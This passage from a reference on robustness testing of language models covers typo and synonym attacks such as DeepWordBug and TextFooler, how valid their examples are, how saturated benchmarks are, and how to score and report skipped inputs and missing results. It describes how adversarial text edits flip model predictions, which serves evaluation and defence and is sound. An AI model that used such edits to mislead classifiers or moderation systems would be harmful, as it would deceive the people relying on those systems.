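Success fell by 71 to 88 points, while the average ratings for meaning rose to around 4, so most of the original successes were probably not fair tests of the model. BERT may still handle synonyms poorly despite the low figures for the stricter version, because strict limits may also block some fair substitutions. Removing only the limit on word similarity raised the success rate to between 53 and 87 per cent, so a model's apparent robustness can depend heavily on where the tester sets one threshold.

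Spelling attacks have the same problem when they make many edits. In a study by Chen and colleagues, people judged only 31.5 per cent of typo-based examples valid, compared with 20.0 per cent for synonym attacks and 25.5 per cent for attacks using words that fit the context. One heavily edited review from another attack contained the phrase "grwat lezps of fith". But in Pruthi and colleagues' test, a single edit almost never obscured the sentiment. The number of edits probably matters more for validity than whether they change letters or words.

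Gupta and colleagues used GPT-4 to determine the correct answers to examples altered by five attacks. On MNLI, the correct answer had changed in about 40 per cent of the examples from three of the attacks, and in a larger share from a fourth. These rates are approximate because GPT-4 was wrong in an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of cases.

They also proposed a stricter standard, under which an attack succeeds only if it changes the model's answer, leaves the correct answer the same and gets past a detector for altered text. By this standard, the success rate of DeepWordBug, a character attack, fell by 51.5 points on MNLI and 20.3 points on news topics. TextFooler's success rate against one version of GPT-2 fell from 94.9 to 6 per cent, but the researchers had trained the detector on TextFooler's examples. An attacker who knew about the detector could presumably do better.

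### When a benchmark gets too easy

Fixed test sets also stop being informative once most good models pass them. Gupta and colleagues collected 101 pairs of training and test sets from research papers and fine-tuned 19 models of different sizes. For 14 of the pairs, at least one model scored over 90 per cent on ordinary test data and lost no more than three points on a test set from a different source. They advise against using those pairs for further research on how models handle unfamiliar data.

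Some test sets designed to be difficult had become easy too. The best model scored 97.9 per cent on Breaking NLI, a 2018 set that tests simple relationships between words. On four sentiment tests, the best scores ranged from 94.5 to 99.6 per cent. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room to distinguish good models from better ones.

The models still failed at basic skills. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned all 19 models to recognise duplicate questions, and each was more than 89 per cent accurate on the ordinary test. On CheckList's simple examples, one small model's accuracy fell to 51 per cent. No model exceeded 95 per cent on even half of the 53 CheckList tests, and on seven of them none exceeded 60 per cent. Larger models generally did better, though the gains levelled off. A near-perfect score on an old stress test is therefore poor evidence that a model has mastered the task.

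Stored attacks may also exploit flaws particular to one model. The typos that Gan and colleagues chose to mislead Mistral-7B, for example, had only a small effect on GPT-4. A new model can therefore score well on an old collection without being robust, because nobody searched for its weak points. Searching again for each model solves this, but it gives the models different inputs, which makes their scores harder to compare.

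### How the tests compare

The table compares a single random typo with the broader tests. The numbers come from individual studies and would differ for other models and texts.

| Test | What changes | Search for failures | How testers check the answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random typo | Spelling of one word | None | Word list and a human check of a sample | Two runs per input, or three with a rerun control |
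| Word substitution | Choice of words | A program tries synonyms until the answer changes | Similarity limits, a grammar checker and human ratings | 77 to 3,226 runs per sentence in Morris and colleagues' tests |
| Paraphrase | Wording and sentence structure | Optional | People confirm that the meaning is the same | Writing or generating the paraphrases, and checking them |
| Misleading sentence | Surrounding text | Optional | People confirm that the answer is the same | Writing and checking the sentences |
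| Adversarial NLI | Whatever the writers think of | People try to fool a model | People judge the correct label | Writers' time, but cheap to reuse |
| AdvGLUE | Several kinds of change | Automatic attacks | People check the altered texts | Human checks, but cheap to reuse |
| CheckList | One ability at a time | None | Templates with known answers, or expected changes in output | A few hours to write new tests |
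| FLUKE | 17 kinds of change | None | Four annotators per example, for the classification tasks | 7,233 euros for four classification tasks |

FLUKE cost a little over one euro for each of the roughly 6,800 examples the researchers kept. They rejected GPT-4o's output when it didn't make the requested change, wasn't fluent or left the answer unclear. For most kinds of change, 70 to 90 per cent of the examples passed the first check, but only half did when GPT-4o had to replace a simple word with one that has a prefix or suffix. For mathematics and instruction following, they used only the more reliable kinds of change and checked the examples themselves, which reduced the work.

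A less laborious way to test whether a model reads carefully is to use a contrast set, a group of nearly identical examples with different correct answers. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work in which one expert could build a good set of 1,000 examples in about a week. The model has to get every example in a group right, so it can't pass by giving the same answer each time.

### Where a single-letter test is still the better choice

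The strongest argument for a single-letter test is that it requires few resources. Testing 400 inputs with a rerun control takes 1,200 model runs and no annotation beyond a quick check of some of the edits. At the rate in Morris and colleagues' tests, GeneticAttack would need about 1.3 million runs for 400 sentences.

The edits are also realistic. Chen and colleagues say that both ordinary users and attackers produce typos, but they expect irrelevant added sentences mainly from attackers. They warn that automatic filters for unnatural text may remove realistic typos. Keller and colleagues argue that people who post on a forum often don't know which model moderates it and can't see its scores, so untuned misspellings are more plausible there than a search guided by the model's output.

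The test is easy to repeat because the edits don't depend on the model. A tester can reuse the stored inputs, or draw new edits if the old ones have become too familiar. The test also needs no labels. When an answer changes, the tester knows which letter was different, so the failure is easier to investigate than one caused by a complete rewrite.

Other simple invariance tests share most of these advantages, and some find more failures. In Ribeiro and colleagues' tests, adding a random web address or user name to a tweet changed 24.8 per cent of the Amazon service's predictions, while a letter swap changed 10.4 per cent. Replacing one place name with another changed 20.8 per cent of the Google service's predictions, twice as many as a letter swap. A developer who already has a program for typos could add both tests in an afternoon.

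Testing negation and word order takes a little more thought, because the tester has to know what the new answer should be. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 language-technology practitioners two hours each to test a model that recognised duplicate questions. The six who worked without guidance tried typos, vocabulary, synonyms and a few questions about who did what, but not negation. They found an average of 2.2 faults they considered worth fixing. Another six, who were given only a short list of abilities to test, found an average of 5.5.

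## How to read skipped and missing results

Any of these tests can leave some inputs, or a whole model, without a score. A skipped input is one the tester left alone for a stated reason. A missing result is a score that doesn't exist or that nobody published. Neither is a pass or a failure, and what a reader can conclude depends on the cause.

### Reasons for a gap

| Reason | What a reader can conclude | What the tester can do |
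|---|---|---|
| The model takes no text | The test doesn't apply | Use a test designed for the model's inputs |
| The rules allow no edit to any word | Nothing about typos in this input | Count it separately, or relax the rules |
| The clean answer was already wrong | The model fails here without a typo | Count it as an error in robust accuracy, but still edit it in a flip test |
| The run failed | Usually nothing about the model | Run it again |
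| The model refused, or the program couldn't extract an answer | The typo may have caused the problem | Read the replies |
| Nobody ran the test | Nothing | Run it |
| Someone ran it but didn't publish the result | Very little | Ask for the result, or run the test independently |

A model that takes no text can still be brittle in other ways. *RobustSeiz* (2026), for example, tests software that detects epileptic seizures in recordings of brain activity, using disturbances suited to those recordings. Many current models accept both text and images. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposed format for evaluation reports, would have developers state whether a result used text alone or both. The distinction matters in typo tests because a clear picture may make up for a misspelled question.

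Failed runs are common in large evaluations. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) describes a collection of results from 18 frontier models in which 47,521 of 1,106,964 entries, or 4.29 per cent, were missing. The main cause it gives is that some model versions had become unavailable, which is not evidence of how those versions would have answered. Other failures may be related to the edit. If 2 of 500 clean prompts run out of time but 20 of the edited ones do, the typos may be making the model's replies longer. Testers should compare the number of failures before and after the edit.

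Refusals need the most judgement. If a chatbot answers the clean question but says it can't understand the edited one, the user has lost an answer, and a tester who has read the reply can reasonably count that as a flip. If it refuses both times, the outputs match, but the program shouldn't count the match as a pass because the typo had no answer to change.

### What "skipped" means in TextAttack

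*What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page for the open-source attack tool TextAttack, shows the tool running DeepWordBug, the 2018 character attack, on a small recurrent network that classifies film reviews. TextAttack skips any review that the network already misclassifies, because there is no correct answer to change.

| Outcome | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Skipped because the clean answer was wrong | 43 |
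| Broken by the attack | 128 |
| Resisted the attack | 29 |
| Total | 200 |

The page calculates three figures from these counts:

clean accuracy = 157 / 200 = 78.5 per cent

attack success rate = 128 / 157 = 81.5 per cent

robust accuracy = 29 / 200 = 14.5 per cent.

The attack success rate leaves out the 43 skipped reviews because the tool never attacked them. Robust accuracy counts them in the total but not as passes, because the network misclassified them before any attack. Counting them as passes would give (43 + 29) / 200, or 36 per cent, instead of the correct 29 / 200, or 14.5 per cent.

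The page at one point mistakenly refers to "the 157 successful attacks", but 157 attacks were attempted and 128 succeeded. If all 157 had succeeded, robust accuracy would be zero. The example also isn't a single-character test, since the attack changed 15.5 per cent of the words on average, or about three words in a typical 19-word review.

"Skipped" can mean something else in another program. The outline for making edited inputs, earlier in this reference, skips a text when it has no eligible word, whether or not the model classifies it correctly. Such texts could be hard to spot in TextAttack's results. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) reports that none of the tool's built-in attacks change very common words, and that its version of Pruthi and colleagues' attack also sets a minimum word length. A review that read only "It is what it is" would probably have no word that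 this attack could change. If the model classified the review correctly, it would count as having resisted the attack under TextAttack's definitions, even though the attack changed nothing.

Counting such a review toward robust accuracy is defensible, since an attacker who followed the same rules couldn't change the model's prediction either. But the result isn't evidence that the model tolerates typos, because edits outside those rules might easily change the prediction.

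### Why the attack success rate can mislead

When an attack covers every input that the model first answers correctly,

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

A model with 95 per cent clean accuracy and a 50 per cent attack success rate has a robust accuracy of 47.5 per cent. A second model with 60 per cent clean accuracy and a 40 per cent attack success rate has a robust accuracy of 36 per cent. The second model looks better because its attack success rate is lower, but it gives fewer right answers both with and without an attack.

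This reversal happens in real results. Morris and colleagues trained the same kind of film-review classifier in different ways and ran several attacks on each version. The table shows their results for the attack based on Pruthi and colleagues' typos. The success rates can be calculated from the two accuracies.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
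| Ordinary | 77.3% | 59.0% | 23.7% |
| With examples from DeepWordBug (75 rounds) | 73.2% | 58.3% | 20.3% |
| With examples from TextFooler, a synonym attack (20 rounds) | 61.9% | 52.6% | 15.0% |

The classifier trained on TextFooler's examples got the fewest reviews right under the typo attack, even though it looked best on success rates alone. The training had lowered its clean accuracy by 15 points before the attack began. It also raised robust accuracy against TextFooler itself from 2.2 to 29.6 per cent, but a developer worried about typos would have been better off with ordinary training.

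The success rate is also measured on different inputs for each model. A weaker model is attacked only on the reviews it gets right, which are probably the easier ones. One remedy is to compare success rates on the inputs that both models first answered correctly, and to report robust accuracy on the full set as well. The success rate is more useful for comparing two attacks on the same model, because both are tried on the same inputs.

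### When gaps bias the score

Leaving inputs out does no harm if they would have given the same results, on average, as the inputs tested. Otherwise the score is biased. If *s* is the share of inputs tested, *r*₁ is the flip rate among them and *r*₂ is the rate the untested inputs would have had, then

flip rate for all inputs = *s* × *r*₁ + (1 − *s*) × *r*₂.

Skipping short inputs is likely to bias the flip rate. Suppose a company tests a program that sorts customer messages, and the test edits only words of four letters or more. It would skip messages such as "Is it on yet?" A typo there would damage one of only four words and leave little context to make up for it, so short messages may well flip more often than long ones. If the 76 per cent of messages that were tested have a flip rate of 5 per cent, and the skipped 24 per cent would have had a rate of 15 per cent, the rate for all messages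 is 7.4 per cent. Testing more messages under the same rules would make the 5 per cent estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the bias.

The bias could also go the other way. If most of the short messages are replies such as "no" or "ok", and the program sorts nearly all of them into the same category, an edit might rarely change the result. To check, the tester can allow edits to shorter words in a sample of the skipped messages and report those results separately.

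Skipping inputs that the model first got wrong makes sense in an attack, but it also biases a flip test. In the earlier 400-input scoring example, the model first got 40 inputs wrong, and 12 of those answers changed. Leaving out those 40 inputs would lower the flip rate from 8 to 5.6 per cent.

### Best and worst cases

A tester who doesn't know how the missing inputs would have turned out can still calculate limits. Suppose the plan was to test 500 inputs, but only 380 produced a usable comparison, and 19 of those flipped. The observed flip rate is 19 / 380, or 5.0 per cent. For all 500 inputs, the possible range is

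best case: 19 / 500 = 3.8 per cent

worst case: (19 + 120) / 500 = 27.8 per cent.

In the best case, none of the 120 missing inputs would have flipped, and in the worst case, all of them would have. The two cases are 24 percentage points apart because 24 per cent of the inputs are missing.

This range measures a different uncertainty from a confidence interval. The 95 per cent Wilson interval for 19 flips in 380 is 3.2 to 7.7 per cent. It accounts for chance in the choice of inputs, but it applies to all 500 only if the missing ones are like the rest. A cautious range that covers both problems runs from 2.4 per cent, the lower end of the interval for 19 in 500, to 31.9 per cent, the upper end of the interval for 139 in 500.

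The worst case is usually too pessimistic to guide a decision. It is often more helpful to ask how many of the missing inputs would have to flip to change the conclusion. If the company's limit is 10 per cent, it would take more than 50 flips in the full set of 500 to exceed it, so at least 32 of the 120 missing inputs would have to flip. That is about 27 per cent, more than five times the observed rate. Someone who knows what the missing inputs look like can judge whether this is plausible.

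Recording why results are missing can narrow the range considerably. Suppose that 90 of the 120 inputs had no eligible word, 20 runs failed and 10 replies had no answer the program could extract. If the company only wants to know about messages that its rules can edit, the total is 410 and the range is 4.6 to 12.0 per cent. The tester then repeats the 20 failed runs and finds one flip, and reads the 10 replies and finds four. That makes 24 flips in 410, or 5.9 per cent, with no results missing. The tester has to say in the report that this figure covers only editable messages. The range for all 500 is still 4.8 to 22.8 per cent, because the other 90 have no result.

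### A missing score in an overall rating

Gaps also affect ratings that combine several tests. In this example, nobody has published a robustness score for model A.

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Reading | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Robustness | missing | 0.70 |

The choice of leader depends on how the rating treats the gap.

| Treatment | Model A | Model B | Leader |
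|---|---|---|---|
| Average the scores each model has | 0.85 | 0.80 | A |
| Leave robustness out for both | 0.85 | 0.83 | A |
| Enter zero for the missing score | 0.64 | 0.80 | B |
| Give the lowest and highest possible averages | 0.64 to 0.89 | 0.80 | Unknown |

Averaging the available scores amounts to assuming that A's robustness score is 0.85, the average of its other three. It also penalises B for publishing its weakest result, since B would score 0.83 without it. If ratings work this way, a developer can raise its model's rating by withholding any score below the model's average.

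Entering zero for A removes that incentive but is false, because nobody has measured A's robustness as zero. Leaving the test out for both models allows a fair comparison of their knowledge, mathematics and reading, provided the rating isn't presented as covering robustness.

Giving the range makes the uncertainty explicit and lets the reader work out what A would need in order to lead. With *x* as its missing score, A leads if

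(0.90 + 0.80 + 0.85 + *x*) / 4 > 0.80,

which means that *x* has to exceed 0.65. B's robustness score is 0.13 below the average of its other scores. A similar shortfall would put A at about 0.72, just enough to lead. But one model is very thin evidence about another, and the honest answer is to test A.

### Ranking models when scores are missing

*Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that uses each model's rank on a test instead of its score. For each test, the method considers every complete ranking that keeps the scored models in their observed order. If model 1 beat model 2 and model 3 has no score, the possible rankings are 3–1–2, 1–3–2 and 1–2–3. Model 3 is ahead of model 1 in one of these and ahead of model 2 in two.

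The method treats all of these rankings as equally likely. It follows that an untested model is ahead of the *r*th best of *k* tested models in a share

*r* / (*k* + 1)

of the rankings. If neither of two models has a score, each is ahead of the other half the time. The method adds up these shares over all the tests and ranks the models by their totals, an approach known as the Borda count. It can also do this question by question when the individual results are available.

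In the example with models A and B, A wins two of the three tests that both have taken and gets half a point for robustness, so it leads by 2.5 to 1.5. It couldn't fall behind even with a robustness score of zero, because the two models would then have two wins each. Averages give a different answer because they depend on the size of each win. Himmi and colleagues also provide a margin of error for the share of comparisons that one model wins,

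√(−ln *δ* / 2*z*),

where *z* is the number of times the two models were compared and *δ* sets the confidence level. With three comparisons and a *δ* of 0.1, the margin is about 0.62 either way. That is far too wide to say that A is better than B.

To test the method, the researchers removed scores at random from four collections of benchmark results and compared the new ranking with the one from the complete data. Their method did better than averaging the remaining scores, improving rank correlation by more than 10 points when roughly 5 to 40 per cent of the scores were missing. The treatment of gaps can also change which system ranks first, since the two methods picked the same top system in only 10 to 52 per cent of cases, depending on the collection.

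One of their examples is based on XTREME, a benchmark covering many languages. It has ten systems, and 18 of the 40 scores are missing. The table shows four of the systems.

| System | Classification | Sentence structure | Question answering | Sentence retrieval | Rank by average | Rank by Himmi and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 90.3 | missing | 76.3 | 93.7 | 3 | 1 |
| M4 | 88.3 | missing | missing | missing | 2 | 7 |
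| M5 | missing | missing | missing | missing | 10 | 6 |
| M7 | missing | missing | missing | 92.6 | 1 | 5 |

M7 ranks first by average score, although M0 beat it on the only test M7 took. M7 was not tested on question answering, where every tested system scored between 73 and 77, so its average does not include one of these lower scores. A model with no score on a hard robustness test would get the same advantage.

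The new method fixes this problem, but it places M5, which has no scores, ahead of M4 and two other systems with below-average results. This happens because the method assumes that every possible ranking is equally likely, which puts an untested system in the middle of the field. A developer whose model would finish near the bottom of a typo test would therefore do better not to publish the result.

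Removing scores at random also doesn't test the method against the gaps found in practice. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) points out that public results are concentrated on popular models and benchmarks, and that scores from a model's own developer may be too favourable. Himmi and colleagues' method seems reasonable when scores are missing because of cost or accident, but it is much less convincing when developers choose which scores to publish.

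### Filling the gap with a prediction

Some researchers predict missing scores from existing ones. *Coresets Before Score Sets* used a statistical model to fill most of its missing entries, and filled each remaining entry with the average of that language model's observed results. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) explains that when a model has no results on a benchmark, a prediction can use only that model's results on other benchmarks and other models' results on this one.

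Predictions of missing scores are hard to check because there is no measured score to compare them with. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) therefore tests its method by hiding known scores and predicting them. Good results on hidden scores may not carry over to scores that are missing for a reason.

Predicting robustness from ordinary benchmarks seems especially risky, since Altıntaş and colleagues found that models with similar clean scores can differ widely under noise. A prediction can help a developer decide whether to run a test, but it isn't a test result. *Evaluation Cards*, the EvalEval Coalition's public database of evaluation results, leaves a cell empty if the developer hasn't published a score.

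### How often developers publish robustness results

No audit from 2025 or 2026 seems to have counted how often developers publish results on typing errors, but several recent audits of related tests found large gaps.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes a table of results for seven leading models on nine benchmarks for safety and responsible use. Most of the 63 cells are empty, and only Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two of the benchmarks. Almost all the developers published scores on general ability tests such as MMLU. The report includes robustness in its definition of responsible AI, but none of the nine benchmarks measures tolerance of typing errors.

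Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models. They found that results on social impacts were sparse and often superficial, and that reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined. Their interviews suggest that developers tended to give these disclosures low priority unless they helped sell the product or satisfied a regulator. The same cause could explain missing robustness results, though robustness wasn't one of the study's seven topics.

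Someone may have run a test even if its cell is empty. Stanford HAI notes that developers test their models internally but rarely publish results on benchmarks that outsiders can compare. The *Evaluation Cards* website treats a missing entry as "a claim not made", and adds that silence about a safety benchmark is informative.

A missing score is weaker evidence of a bad result when missing scores are common. Suppose half of all models would do badly on a typo test. If developers published 90 per cent of good results and 10 per cent of bad ones, a model without a published score would have a 90 per cent chance of being a bad one. If they published 10 per cent of good results and 5 per cent of bad ones, the chance would be 51 per cent, barely above the original 50. Published typo results seem rare enough for the second case to be closer to the truth, so a missing score is weak evidence against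 any particular model.

Published scores can have gaps too. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed 101,955 results for 5,816 models. At least one setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and the temperature was missing for 93.9 per cent. For 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a result, so readers usually can't check a score against a second source.

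Scores for the same model on the same test may differ between sources by more than any likely effect of a typo. One organisation reported 20.9 per cent for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, and another reported 61.8 per cent. A reader who compared a score on clean text from one source with a score on edited text from another could find a large loss or gain that had nothing to do with spelling.

### A short reporting template

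*RobustSeiz* argues that researchers need "a shared reporting contract" as well as shared scoring software to compare robustness claims. In its template, researchers state whether a result covers all or only part of the evaluation. A single-character test needs only a few lines. The table shows them for the test of 500 inputs, before the tester repeats the failed runs or reads the unclear replies.

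| Line | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs planned | 500 |
| Skipped because no word was eligible | 90 |
| Eligible inputs | 410 |
| Skipped because the clean answer was wrong | 0 |
| Failed runs | 20 |
| Refusals and replies with no extractable answer | 10 |
| Inputs tested | 380 |
| Flips | 19 |
| Observed flip rate | 5.0% |
| 95 per cent interval | 3.2% to 7.7% |
| Possible range for eligible inputs | 4.6% to 12.0% |
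| Possible range for all planned inputs | 3.8% to 27.8% |

The counts should add up, so that a reader can trace every planned input to a result or a reason the result is missing. Here, 90 + 20 + 10 + 380 = 500. The report should also give the clean accuracy, the editing rules, the result of the rerun control and the model's settings. *EvalCards* adds the prompts and a list of the languages tested, since a claim that a model supports many languages doesn't show which ones were tested.

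Results for a chosen-edit attack need separate lines for the inputs attacked, broken and resisted. TextAttack's example would list 200 inputs planned, 43 skipped because the model got them wrong before any edit, 157 attacked, 128 broken and 29 resisted. The attack success rate is 128 of 157, or 81.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 74.7 to 86.8 per cent. Robust accuracy is 29 of 200, or 14.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 10.3 to 20.0 per cent.
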